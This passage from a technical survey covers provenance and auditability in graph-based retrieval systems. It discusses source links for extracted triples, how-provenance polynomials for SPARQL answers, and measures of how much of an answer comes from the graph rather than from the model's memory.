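All three lines use the same relation, but only the last involves interpretation. Software split the document into chunks, and an auditor can confirm this by checking that the chunk's text appears on the page. The model produced the subgraph by interpreting the chunk, and comparing strings won't show whether it did so correctly. A statement in the subgraph may therefore not come from the encyclopedia, even though the chunk certainly does.

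TrustGraph keeps these links in a named graph called `urn:graph:source`, separate from the facts, so that searches for facts don't return provenance triples. A third graph, `urn:graph:retrieval`, holds a trace of each query, including the statements that the system selected and the model's stated reason for choosing each one. A reviewer can follow both sets of links from an answer to a statement, and from there to the subgraph, chunk, page and document. The documentation calls this "a complete audit trail from answer to source". Every step does have a link, but no link points to anything smaller than a chunk of text, so the reviewer still has to find the sentence that states the fact, if there is one.

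### Pointing to the exact words

*TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating GraphRAG systems, describes a pipeline with more precise source links. The pipeline extracts statements one sentence at a time and stores each with its document, section, paragraph number, sentence number and the sentence itself. A reviewer can check such a link in seconds. But many facts take more than one sentence to express. "He directed Firth in it" is useless without the sentence that names the director and the film, so a pipeline that reads sentences separately has to work out what "he" and "it" refer to first, or it will miss the fact.

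Another option is to have the model quote its evidence. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), the model returns a supporting passage with each triple, and a program looks for that passage in the text of the PDF. The program scores similarity from 0 to 100 to allow for small differences, such as those from converting the PDF to text. When passages that explain tables and figures were excluded, 1.44% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotations failed at a threshold of 80 and 0.63% at 70.

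These rates of invented quotations are low, but a similarity score can miss a change that reverses the meaning. "Tom Hooper has worked with a Best Actor winner" and "Tom Hooper has never worked with a Best Actor winner" score about 94 on the basic ratio in RapidFuzz, the software library the researchers chose. Requiring an exact match would catch the extra word, but even a real quotation may not support the triple next to it, so a person or another model has to read the two together.

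### How often extracted statements fail

Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count and which statements they sample. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) analysed all 6,014 triples that a research agent had extracted in its first round of reading, across 100 tasks, and found problems with 2.4%. Of all the triples, 1.48% were related to the evidence but went beyond it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted it. The system often finds later evidence that confirms a loosely related triple. This improves its accuracy, but an auditor then needs a link to the later evidence, because the original source still doesn't state the fact.

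*Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026) found a much higher rate. Its system adds relations that ordinary extraction misses by reading each chunk separately. The researchers sampled 1,000 added triples from each of four datasets and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judge them. It rated 84.35% as factually correct given the source document and 81.54% as supported by the chunk they cited. Nearly one in five triples therefore cited a chunk that didn't support it. Some of these triples must still have been correct, because more triples were correct than had a supporting citation. The model's judgments agreed fairly well with those of people who labeled 100 triples.

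The difference matters more when an answer depends on several statements. For each name, the directors question needs three statements, covering an award, a collaboration and a nationality. If errors were independent, about 7% of such answers would have at least one bad link at a 2.4% error rate, and about 46% would at 18.46%. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster in difficult documents, but they suggest that an auditor should know the particular graph's error rate before trusting its links.

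The main problem may be relations that the model distorts rather than invents. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports a manual comparison of 64 extracted relations with their cited chunks. Half came from cases where the graph had failed a fact check, so the sample can't give an overall error rate. Even in those cases, the source usually contained the relation, but the model had misstated it, for example by dropping a condition. A model might read that Hooper was in talks to direct an actor and write that the two worked together. This kind of error is harder to spot than an invention because a reviewer who opens the chunk finds both names and the right topic.

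Hedges are easily lost in the same way. Vitali and Pasqual point out that "X proves" and "X supposes" express very different degrees of commitment, which a neutral provenance relation does not distinguish. They propose grouping statements by the source's attitude, so that software can reason about what someone believes without treating it as fact. A system that extracts a plain triple from "Kemp supposes that Leonardo painted it" discards the information this scheme needs.

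Developers can use a second model to filter out bad triples, but it can check a triple against its source only if it is given the source text. In *Less is More* (2025), the judge receives only the subject, relation and object and returns a reliability score, so it can assess only whether the triple is plausible. It might reject a surprising fact that the document states and keep a familiar one that the document never mentions. *GraphMERT* (2025) gives its judge the source text along with each triple. The judge also checks whether the relation makes sense, because a triple can be malformed even when the fact it expresses appears in the text.

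### Merged, synthesised and outdated facts

A link that is correct when the system creates it can become misleading later. Daniel Chalef, whose team built the open-source framework Graphiti to give AI agents a memory, lists several ways this happens in his talk *Citation Needed* (2026). He imagines an agent that tells a doctor, "patient has a penicillin allergy." The fact came from a health record, a lab report and something the patient typed into a chat. A doctor would weigh these differently, but a single source identifier can point to only one.

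Graphiti keeps the original texts, which it calls episodes, as nodes in the graph and links each fact to all the episodes it was derived from. Developers can tag an episode as, say, a verified clinical record, and facts derived from it inherit the tag. If a fact comes from three episodes and only two are verified, the application needs a rule for how to treat it. Chalef argues that any one source for an allergy should be enough to block a prescription, but that every source should be verified for a record that the patient consented to a procedure. The links let the application apply either rule.

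Merging nodes is another common way to lose a source. A system that finds "Jay Smith" in one document and "John Smith" in another may treat them as the same person. The merged node has to keep the links from both, or some facts will silently lose their sources. If the merge was a mistake, every link may still lead to the right document even though some of the facts are about a different person. A pointer to the exact words helps here, because the reviewer can see the original name. Recording the merge as a separate activity would also help, because someone could then undo it.

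Developers can't avoid the risk by never merging nodes. *Less is More* proves that, without merging, graph retrieval does no better than ordinary retrieval when both use the same methods to augment the prompt and generate the answer. For example, if Colin Firth the award winner and Colin Firth the actor in Hooper's film are separate nodes, no path leads from the award to Hooper.

Facts also go out of date. In Chalef's example, a customer loves Adidas shoes until a pair falls apart three months later. Graphiti keeps the old fact, adds the date it stopped being valid and links it to the episode that overturned it. An auditor can then see which facts the graph treated as current when the system gave an earlier answer. If the system had overwritten the old fact, the auditor could only compare that answer with the updated graph.

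Deletion is harder to handle. When a patient asks a clinic to delete their chat, Graphiti removes a fact only if no remaining episode supports it. The allergy survives because two other sources remain, while a contact preference that came only from the chat disappears. This works if each source is sufficient alone. But suppose one episode reports a rash after amoxicillin, another notes that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and the model combined them to infer the allergy. If the clinic deletes the first episode, the fact stays in the graph because it is still linked to the second, although no remaining episode reports a reaction. To apply the deletion rule correctly, the system also needs a record of whether the sources are alternatives or the fact depends on all of them together.

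### Sources that disagree

A standard nanopublication cannot record that ten papers support a claim and two contradict it. Menotti and colleagues add an optional graph for this evidence, written in PROV-K, their extension of PROV-O. The PROV-K relations `supportedBy` and `conflictingWith` link a claim to individual sentences, which covers part of what PROV leaves to its users. They published 197,511 gene–cancer claims from CoreKB in this form.

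CoreKB applies two tests to each claim, and PROV-K can record the result. The first test checks for enough informative evidence. The second compares the probabilities of the gene's two most likely roles, for example that it promotes cancer or suppresses it, and requires a gap of more than 0.4. A claim with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.30 would fail the second test, because the gap is only 0.35. The record can include the failed test along with the score and threshold, which a reader would need to dispute the verdict.

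The relations depend on software that classified more than a million sentences from 251,038 articles. A sentence counts as supporting a claim if the software assigned the gene the same role as the claim does, so a misread sentence can be recorded as support. The number of supporting sentences also does not show how many independent findings there are, since several articles may report the same experiment.

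### Citing a fact from a graph

Even if the graph has good links for every statement, the model's answer still has to include them. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) describes this as an open problem. A triple such as (Aspirin, treats, Headache) has no author or title. Citing it as "according to Wikidata" doesn't distinguish it from millions of unrelated assertions, so readers can't check it and its contributor gets no credit. Formats such as nanopublications can hold the necessary details, but developers haven't integrated them into language-model systems.

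Silvello wants citations to give credit as well as let readers check claims, which makes the problem harder. If a fact comes from several sources, each should get credit in proportion to its contribution, and some of those sources may have relied on the same earlier work. Fact-checkers don't need credit to be divided this way. An answer that named the graph statement and linked to the passage behind it would be a large improvement for them.

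Graphs change, so the citation should identify the version that the model read. Often it should also give a query and its result on that version. For the directors question, the citation would include the SPARQL query, the version of the graph and the statements behind each name. Silvello considers this the most tractable part of the problem because the system already has the data when it answers. Silvello also calls for a benchmark to score such citations, as researchers have so far developed benchmarks mainly for citations to documents.

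## Answers computed by a database query

Silvello's citation for the directors question would list the statements behind each name. Someone has to guess which statements belong on that list if a model wrote the answer after reading a hundred of them. A database that computes the answer from a SPARQL query finds each name by matching particular statements, so it can return their identifiers with the name, along with a record of how it combined the statements.

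Answers computed by a database query are the easiest kind to trace, and database researchers had worked out the theory of how to trace them by 2007. A reviewer still has to read the source documents and the query, but doesn't have to guess how the database derived the result from the statements in the graph.

### Lineage, why-, where- and how-provenance

Suppose the graph holds five statements about Steven Spielberg and two Best Actor winners:

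```
h1   (Best Actor Oscar, winner, Tom Hanks)
h2   (Tom Hanks, workedWith, Steven Spielberg)
d1   (Best Actor Oscar, winner, Daniel Day-Lewis)
d2   (Daniel Day-Lewis, workedWith, Steven Spielberg)
n    (Steven Spielberg, nationality, American)
```

The query for American directors who have worked with a Best Actor winner returns Spielberg. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys the ways to record how a query produced such an answer. The simplest is lineage, the set of all statements that contributed, which here contains all five. Why-provenance groups them into sets that are each enough to produce the answer, here {h1, h2, n} and {d1, d2, n}.

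Where-provenance lists the places from which the database copied a value. The name "Steven Spielberg" occurs in h2, d2 and n. Which of these counts as the source can depend on how the query is written. In the survey's example, two queries return the same boat-tour company from the same data, but one copies the company's name from a table of agencies and the other copies it from a table of tours.

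How-provenance is a formula. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it with multiplication for statements that the query used together and addition for alternatives. (Their paper uses "why-provenance" for what the survey calls lineage.) For Spielberg the formula is:

```
h1·h2·n + d1·d2·n
```

Each term is a derivation, meaning one complete way to reach the answer, so Spielberg has two.

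A second query looks for American directors who have worked with both Hanks and Day-Lewis, and also checks both men's awards. It returns Spielberg from the same five statements, so the lineage is the same, but the formula is h1·h2·d1·d2·n. If the graph's editors retract h2, Spielberg stays in the first answer and drops out of the second. A PROV record with five `wasDerivedFrom` lines would look the same for both queries.

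The formula also helps identify which statements the database used. The database reached Spielberg's name through both h2 and d2, and either would have been enough without the other. If we tested for use by deleting one statement at a time and rerunning the original query, he would still be in the answer each time, which would wrongly suggest that neither statement played a part.

### Substituting values into the formula

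Green and colleagues call the formula a provenance polynomial. Its algebra is a commutative semiring, a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the rules of school arithmetic. The order of terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. A semiring need not have subtraction or division. Green and colleagues justify this choice of algebra by proving that its rules hold exactly when certain standard laws for rearranging queries hold.

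They also proved that someone can run the query once, keep the polynomial and substitute values for the statements later. The result is the same as attaching the values first and running the query on them. An auditor can therefore put several questions to one stored polynomial:

| Question about Spielberg | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many derivations does he have? | 1 for every statement | 1 + 1 = 2 |
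| Does he stay if editors retract h2? | 0 for h2, 1 for the others | 0 + 1 = 1, so yes |
| Does he stay if editors retract n? | 0 for n, 1 for the others | 0 + 0 = 0, so no |
| Does he stay for a reader who distrusts the source of d1 and d2? | False for d1 and d2, true for the others; "and" replaces multiplication, "or" replaces addition | True |

Green and colleagues were working on ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between organisations. Their original motivation was to pass deletions on and let trust conditions depend on provenance.

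A polynomial would also solve the deletion problem with the penicillin allergy. If the allergy follows from a rash report r together with a drug classification c, its provenance is r·c, and the allergy disappears when the clinic deletes the report. If a lab result l also records the allergy, the provenance is r·c + l, and the allergy remains after the deletion. But this works only when a query or a fixed rule combines the facts. When a model combines two episodes, no database engine has recorded whether the result depended on both, so any formula would be an assumption.

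The number of derivations is a poor measure of how well the graph supports an answer, because it depends on how someone wrote the query. Add a redundant line to the directors query, requiring that the director has worked with somebody. The query returns the same directors, but either actor can now fill the role of "somebody", and Spielberg has four derivations:

```
n·(h1·h2² + h1·h2·d2 + d1·d2·h2 + d1·d2²)
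```

A square means that a derivation used the same statement twice, which does not strengthen the evidence. Cheney and colleagues explain in their survey that the smallest sufficient sets are the same for equivalent queries. Here they are {h1, h2, n} and {d1, d2, n} in both versions, so an auditor comparing the records of two systems should compare these sets.

### Computing a confidence score

Software that extracts statements from text often gives each one a confidence score. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for h1 and d1, 0.8 for h2 and n, and 0.7 for d2. If we treat each score as the probability that the statement is true, the Hanks derivation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, and the Day-Lewis derivation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504.

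Adding these gives 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. The mistake is that both derivations can hold at once, so the sum counts that case twice. The textbook correction for two independent events gives 1 − (1 − 0.576)(1 − 0.504) = 0.790, but this is wrong too. Both derivations need n, so if Spielberg is not American they fail together. The correct calculation takes n out first. Without it, the Hanks pair has a probability of 0.72 and the Day-Lewis pair 0.63:

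```
0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.63)) = 0.717
```

The error grows with the number of winners. With a third winner whose statements have the same scores as Day-Lewis's, the textbook correction gives 0.896, although the probability that Spielberg is American is only 0.8. The correct figure is 0.769.

*SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from drug interactions in which the same mistake turns 0.774 into 0.831. For some queries the exact calculation is #P-hard, so no known method stays fast as the graph grows. In practice, the software can often do the calculation by rewriting each formula so that the alternatives exclude one another and the multiplied parts share no statements. For Spielberg, either the Hanks pair holds, or it fails and the Day-Lewis pair holds. Plain addition and multiplication then give the right result: 0.8 × (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.63) = 0.717.

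Wu and colleagues ran their software on Wikidata's 1.78 billion statements, but they used random probabilities, so they tested its speed but not the accuracy of its scores. A score of 0.717 is only as reliable as the probabilities that the extraction software assigns. The calculation is also correct only if errors in the five statements are independent, and extraction errors probably aren't.

### Negation and optional clauses

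The queries so far only match statements that are present in the graph. Suppose the question is which American directors have worked with a Best Actor winner but have never won Best Director. The graph contains b, (Best Director Oscar, winner, Steven Spielberg), so the query must exclude Spielberg. Ordinary subtraction would fail because taking one from his two derivations leaves one, which would keep him in the answer.

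Asma, Hernández and colleagues, in *Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries*, use an extended algebra called an spm-semiring, short for "SPARQL minus". It has a minus of its own, written ⊖. For counts, a ⊖ b equals a if b is 0, and equals 0 otherwise. Spielberg's formula becomes:

```
(h1·h2·n + d1·d2·n) ⊖ b
```

The result is 0 with b in the graph and 2 without it. The formula therefore shows why Spielberg is missing, and the part after the minus sign shows what editors would have to remove to bring him back. Asma and colleagues call this why-not provenance. If two sources report the award, that part is b1 + b2, and editors would have to remove both statements. Wu and colleagues show that software has to treat such statements as a group. If it subtracts each one separately, Spielberg returns as soon as editors remove either one.

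SPARQL's OPTIONAL clause needs the same minus. It adds a detail where the graph has it and keeps the result without it otherwise. Suppose a query includes birth dates as optional. Let P be Spielberg's formula and o the statement that gives his date of birth. The result with a date has the provenance P·o, and the result without one has P ⊖ o, because it exists only while the date is missing from the graph.

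Answers of this kind follow only if the graph lists every winner, an assumption that the formula does not make explicit. If no editor recorded Spielberg's Best Director award, the query returns him as a director who has never won it, even though every statement in his derivations is true. The auditor has no document to open for the missing award, so someone has to establish separately that the list of winners is complete.

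The earlier *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (2012) handled duplicate results and the difference operation by translating SPARQL into relational algebra, the mathematics of ordinary table databases. This refuted a claim that existing algebras could not handle them. Asma and colleagues prefer spm-semirings because the translation can produce very long formulas.

The method in *Computing How-Provenance for SPARQL Queries via Query Rewriting* (Hernández, Galárraga and Hose, 2021) covers difference but not aggregate functions such as counting, so it produces no polynomial for "How many American directors have worked with a winner?" Chains of any length, such as collaborators of collaborators and so on, are also difficult, because a chain can loop forever and each loop adds a term to the polynomial. Wu and colleagues handle these by discarding any chain that contains a shorter one with the same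 ends. This preserves whether an answer holds and how probable it is, but loses the number of derivations.

### Getting the polynomial from an ordinary database

Most databases do not return polynomials. NPCS, the software by Asma and colleagues, obtains them from an unmodified database by rewriting the query. It requires only that every statement have an identifier. For the directors question, the rewritten query looks roughly like this:

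```
SELECT ?director (CONCAT("(⊕ ", GROUP_CONCAT(?term), ")") AS ?prov)
WHERE {
  << :BestActorOscar :winner ?actor >>      :id ?s1 .
  << ?actor :workedWith ?director >>        :id ?s2 .
  << ?director :nationality :America >>     :id ?s3 .
  BIND(CONCAT("(⊗ ", ?s1, " ", ?s2, " ", ?s3, ")") AS ?term)
}
GROUP BY ?director
```

The lines with double angle brackets contain the original three conditions, and each now also fetches the identifier of the matching statement. The `BIND` line joins the three identifiers into a term, and `GROUP_CONCAT` collects all the terms for the same director. For Spielberg the database returns this text:

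```
(⊕ (⊗ h1 h2 n) (⊗ d1 d2 n))
```

It is the same polynomial as before, written with each sign in front of the items it combines. A version of NPCS for queries that span several databases also records which database supplied each statement.

Asma and colleagues proved that their rewriting rules give a correct polynomial for every answer within the part of SPARQL they cover. However, Wu and colleagues found that the published NPCS program departs from those rules for any query more complex than a plain list of conditions, and they wrote their own version to compare against. An auditor who relies on polynomials should know which implementation produced them.

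Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. Asma and colleagues measured 20% to 30% on the GraphDB database and 25% to 50% on Stardog. Wu and colleagues, using the same synthetic benchmark on GraphDB, found that querying a graph with identifiers took 8.7 times as long as querying one without, and that NPCS took 1.9 times as long again. Part of the difference may come from the disk cache, which Asma and colleagues cleared before each run. Even in Wu and colleagues' tests, NPCS took about half a second per query, including the calculation of probabilities, and a delay that short hardly matters in an audit.

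The size of the output can matter much more. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, queries had chains of six conditions with four choices at each step, and NPCS returned 15.9 GiB of provenance, too much for any reviewer to read. Their own format, which stores each shared part once, took up about a hundredth of the space, but that is still more than 100 megabytes. The directors question produces far less provenance. If the graph holds each fact once, a director's polynomial has at most one term for each of the 97 winners.

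### GraphRAGProv: from the question to the words in the source

A polynomial ends at graph statements, and a model may have misread the text when it wrote them. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, connect the two parts of the trace. In their system a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the graph and the query, but the database computes the answer:

1. The model reads a passage and extracts statements. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" it can extract (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese). It also quotes the words behind the subject, the relation and the object.
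2. A conventional program looks for each quotation in the passage and stores its exact character positions. If it cannot find one, it sends the model a request for a correction. A quotation that it still cannot find does not count as exact evidence.
3. The system stores each extracted statement with its own identifier, linked to the passage and the positions. If two passages give the same fact, the graph keeps two identifiers, which a polynomial can list as alternatives.
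4. The model translates the question into SPARQL.
5. NPCS rewrites the query, and GraphDB runs it and returns each answer with its polynomial.

For a question about the film *Kafr Kasem*, the database returns "Lebanese" with the polynomial id1 ⊗ id2. A user can select either identifier to highlight its source words. No model rewrites the result, and if the query returns nothing, the system does not look for an answer in the text.

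El Amrani and Galárraga tried this on 200 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require facts from more than one place. They kept the first query that ran, even if its answer was wrong.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Question given | 200 | 200 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| System decoded a polynomial | 193 | 118 |
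| Every statement led to its exact source words | 193 | 118 |

These figures measure how often a trace was available. They do not measure accuracy on new questions, because the model had the expected answer and the benchmark's reasoning evidence while it built the graph and wrote the query. The graph also contained only the passages the benchmark marks as relevant, so the system never had to search for them. Even under these favourable conditions, the system produced no answer for a third of the MuSiQue questions. Results on unseen questions in a large document collection would presumably be worse.

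### Correct answers with faulty derivations

All 311 decoded traces passed the system's checks. Every identifier led to a statement, and the quoted words appeared at the recorded locations. El Amrani and Galárraga then examined individual cases and found correct answers that the traces did not justify.

One question was which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The database correctly returned India, and the cited word "Indian" is at the recorded position. But the word describes the film in that sentence, and the model misread it as the director's nationality. The program that locates quotations checks only that the words are there, so it could not detect the error.

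Another question asks when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The database returned 1986, which is again correct, from two statements that their sources support. However, no condition in the query connected the game with its publisher, Acornsoft. The model had seen the expected reasoning and presumably put Acornsoft into the query itself. The database computed the result correctly, but the result does not establish the answer because the query omits the premise that Acornsoft published *Labyrinth*.

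The *Labyrinth* case is the more troubling of the two, since it shows how a model's own knowledge can get into an answer that a database computes. The same thing could happen with the directors question:

```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  VALUES ?director { :StevenSpielberg :TomHooper }
  :BestActorOscar  :winner       ?actor .
  ?actor           :workedWith   ?director .
}
```

Here the model has replaced the nationality condition with its own list of American directors, drawn from its training data, which wrongly includes the British director Tom Hooper. The database returns Hooper with two statements, one recording Colin Firth's award and the other recording that Firth worked with Hooper. Both statements are true and can be linked correctly to their sources, and the trace is complete, but the answer is wrong.

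A complete trace shows what the database computed, but a reviewer still has to compare that with the question, and needs the query as well as the polynomial to do so. Anyone who reads the query above will see that it never checks nationality, but a reader given only Hooper's name and two sound citations has little reason to suspect a problem. A program could flag derivations that lack a statement for one of the question's conditions, but a person or a model would first have to list those conditions, and could leave out the same one the query did.

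A derivation can also be valid even if it differs from the expected one. For a question about the Caledon River, the benchmark lists two supporting passages, but the system found both facts in one of them. An automatic test that compared the system's citations with the benchmark's list would have wrongly reported a missing citation.

### Missing answers

When a query returns nothing, there is no polynomial to inspect. For example, one question asks when the father of a man called Aldobrandino was born. The model had extracted who the father was and when he was born, but it had attached these facts to two different identifiers for him, so the query could not connect them and returned an empty result. El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause by examining the graph and the query directly.

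Why-not provenance covers candidates that a query found and then excluded, such as a director who has won Best Director. It does not help when the query never reached the candidate. The candidate's polynomial is then 0, whether the document lacked the fact, the model failed to extract it, or the graph has two nodes for one person.

A few names missing from a list are harder to notice than an empty result. If the graph has one node for Colin Firth the award winner and another for Colin Firth the actor, the query omits any director whose only Best Actor winner is Firth. Checking the provenance of every name returned would not reveal the omission.

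### How many questions a graph can answer

Graphs built by a language model are often missing the answer. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) reports that on two question sets, HotpotQA and NQ, the constructed graphs contained only 65.8% and 65.5% of the correct answer entities. A system that relied on graph queries alone would therefore have failed on about a third of these questions, however well it wrote the queries. Ordinary text retrieval found passages containing the answer for 88.6% and 86.7% of the questions.

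*In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) attributes the sparseness of such graphs to the short and incomplete output of the models that extract them. It found no strong correlation between a graph's size or density and the performance of the systems that used it. But in those systems a model writes the answer, and it can fill in a missing statement from the surrounding text or its own knowledge, which a query cannot do.

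Ant Group's KAG system first tries to answer from the graph and turns to text passages when that gives no result. In *KAG*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. It answered from retrieved parts of the graph for 33% of the questions in HotpotQA, 34% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18% in MuSiQue. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figure is far below GraphRAGProv's 193 of 200, but KAG did not have the expected answers to work from.

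Answering from the graph where possible lowered KAG's accuracy only slightly. Compared with a version that always used text as well, it ran 12% to 22% faster, and its F1 score, which measures overlap with the expected answer, was 2.2, 0.1 and 0.5 points lower on the three benchmarks. Liang and colleagues attributed the lower scores to wrong or incomplete statements in the graph. They used DeepSeek-V2, and current models would probably extract more of the facts and answer a larger share of questions from the graph.

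A developer who cannot accept empty results needs a fallback. KAG falls back on text, while Liu and colleagues' agent, which also runs queries, falls back on the model's memory. In both cases a model produces the final answer, without a polynomial. The application should therefore label such answers, because users can't tell from the wording whether a query computed an answer. At KAG's rates, about two-thirds of the answers in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and four-fifths of those in MuSiQue would carry the label.

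## How much of an answer comes from the graph

When an agent explores the graph, it is harder to label an answer by how the system produced it, because the answer can combine facts the agent looked up with facts from the model's training.

### Where the model's memory enters

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that explores a knowledge graph in rounds. Given a question about the majority party in Canberra's country, it starts at Canberra and requests the relations attached to it. The model keeps up to three that look relevant, such as "capital of", follows them, and keeps the three best paths. If it judges that these paths are enough to answer the question, it writes the answer. Otherwise, it starts another round from where the paths end. After three unsuccessful rounds, it answers from memory alone.

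The model can also fill gaps from memory when a search succeeds. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia. The agent finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model adds Albanese's party from memory. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a query for the missing relation would return nothing. But an auditor would find no statement in the graph for Albanese's party or for the assumption that the prime minister's party has a majority, which is false under a minority government.

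In *Plan-on-Graph*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2024) tried to make the search more reliable. Their agent splits the question into smaller objectives and keeps notes on what it knows about each. If the paths look wrong, it can go back and try entities it had passed over. However, the model writes these notes from the paths "along with the LLM's own knowledge", so they can mix remembered facts with facts from the graph. When the model decides it knows enough, it answers from the paths, the notes and, again, its own knowledge.

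Neither design requires the model to judge a question's conditions from memory, a practice Liu and colleagues criticise. Chen and colleagues use the example of asking which Taylor Swift song has won an American Music Award. Plan-on-Graph looks up the awards and finds one for "Blank Space". An older kind of agent keeps three other songs, finds no such award for them and answers "Love Story" from memory.

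Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph, both run with GPT-3.5, were asked who controls the place where the film *The Naked and the Dead* is set. Plan-on-Graph found Panama and its president, Juan Carlos Varela. Think-on-Graph's search failed, so the model relied on its own knowledge and named the United States Army. When the whole search fails like this, it is easy to label the answer as coming from the model. Labeling is harder when the agent finds a candidate in the graph but the model uses its own knowledge to decide that the candidate meets the condition, because the search appears to have succeeded.

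### Checking the condition in the graph

Liu and colleagues' alternative is Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR), the agent that explores the graph to compose a query. For the question about American directors who have worked with a Best Actor winner, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model starts from the award and chooses relations to follow, first `winner` and then `workedWith`. At each step it keeps the three best relations and stores the alternatives in case it has to go back. It never chooses among the actors, so it doesn't drop any winners.
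2. The model judges whether this main chain fits the question and has reached the right kind of entity, in this case directors.
3. If a condition remains, the model restates it as a separate question: "Among all directors, who is from America?" It then builds a second chain from the directors through `nationality` to America.
4. The agent joins both chains in one SPARQL query, and the database returns the directors who satisfy it.

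If only the second chain fails, the database still returns the candidates, but the model filters them from memory and may again wrongly count Tom Hooper as American. If the main chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory.

One test question asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. CCoR's main chain found eight teams, and its second chain looked up their fight songs, which left only the Washington Huskies football team. CCoR called the model six times, while the two older agents called it 32 and 30 times. Both older agents fell back on the model's memory and answered "University of Washington", which is the right institution but not a team.

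### Calculating the Knowledge-Grounded Rate

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish an answer from the graph from a lucky or well-informed guess. Liu and colleagues therefore define a Knowledge-Grounded Rate. Each answer gets a weight of 1 if it comes entirely from executing queries on the graph. It gets 0.5 if the graph supplies partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the model completes the answer using its own knowledge. An answer from memory alone gets 0. The rate is the average weight:

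```
rate = (1 × graph answers + 0.5 × mixed answers + 0 × memory answers) / all answers
```

Here are three invented systems that each answer ten questions:

| System | Graph | Mixed | Memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | (4 + 2) / 10 = 60% |
| B | 6 | 0 | 4 | (6 + 0) / 10 = 60% |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 | (2 + 4) / 10 = 60% |

Systems B and C have equal rates, but an auditor could completely trace six of B's answers and only two of C's. The weight also stays at 0.5 however much the model added, so an answer with two conditions from the graph and one from memory gets the same credit as an answer with one from the graph and two from memory.

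Liu and colleagues tested the agents with GPT-4.1-mini on two sets of questions about Freebase, a public knowledge graph that is no longer updated. About three-quarters of the 1,639 questions in WebQSP have no extra condition, while nearly two-thirds of the 3,520 in ComplexWebQuestions have one. As a comparison without access to the graph, they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

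| Method | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: rate | ComplexWebQuestions: F1 | ComplexWebQuestions: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 46.4 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

The first row gives the best reason for having such a measure. Without the graph, the model reached an F1 of 46.4 on WebQSP, so a developer looking only at accuracy could easily credit the graph with answers the model could give without it. On ComplexWebQuestions, Think-on-Graph's F1 was only six points higher than plain prompting's.

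The published averages don't give the three shares, but they do set limits on them. Think-on-Graph's rate of 30.3 would imply that about 39% of its answers came from memory alone if all the others were mixed, and about 70% if none were. The same calculation gives these ranges for ComplexWebQuestions:

| System | Entirely from the graph | From memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 0–30% | 39–70% |
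| Plan-on-Graph | 0–37% | 26–63% |
| CCoR | 38–69% | 0–31% |

CCoR is clearly better on this measure, but even its record could be incomplete for more than half of its answers.

Its advantage comes largely from the second chain. When Liu and colleagues removed this chain and had the model check conditions from memory, the rate on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 69.1 to 49.8, while F1 fell only from 57.8 to 52.0. The model's answers from memory were evidently correct for many of the conditions, as they were for Steven Spielberg's nationality. An auditor loses more than the change in accuracy suggests, because the correct judgments can no longer be traced to a lookup.

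Better models may need their memory less often. On 500 questions with conditions, CCoR's rate rose from 61.9 with GPT-4.1-mini to 77.3 with GPT-5.4-mini, although the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose only from 68.4% to 70.2%. The older agents were not run with the newer model, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the systems would remain.

They also multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1. For CCoR on ComplexWebQuestions it is 0.691 × 57.8, or 39.9, compared with 12.5 for Think-on-Graph and 15.7 for Plan-on-Graph. Faithful-F1 is a poor guide to how many correct answers came from the graph, because it multiplies two averages. Suppose two systems each get half their questions right, and each produces half its answers by query and the rest from memory. The first system's queries return all of its correct answers, while the second's return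 only wrong ones. Both have a Faithful-F1 of 25, but multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would give the first system 50 and the second 0.

### Why another study found at least 90%

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same two benchmarks in *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* and got a much more reassuring result. For each question with at least one correct answer, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was based on the retrieved facts (1) or not (0). The average was at least 0.9 on both benchmarks, whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini had written the answers. The researchers call this a "hallucination score", although a high value means that the judge found less reliance on memory.

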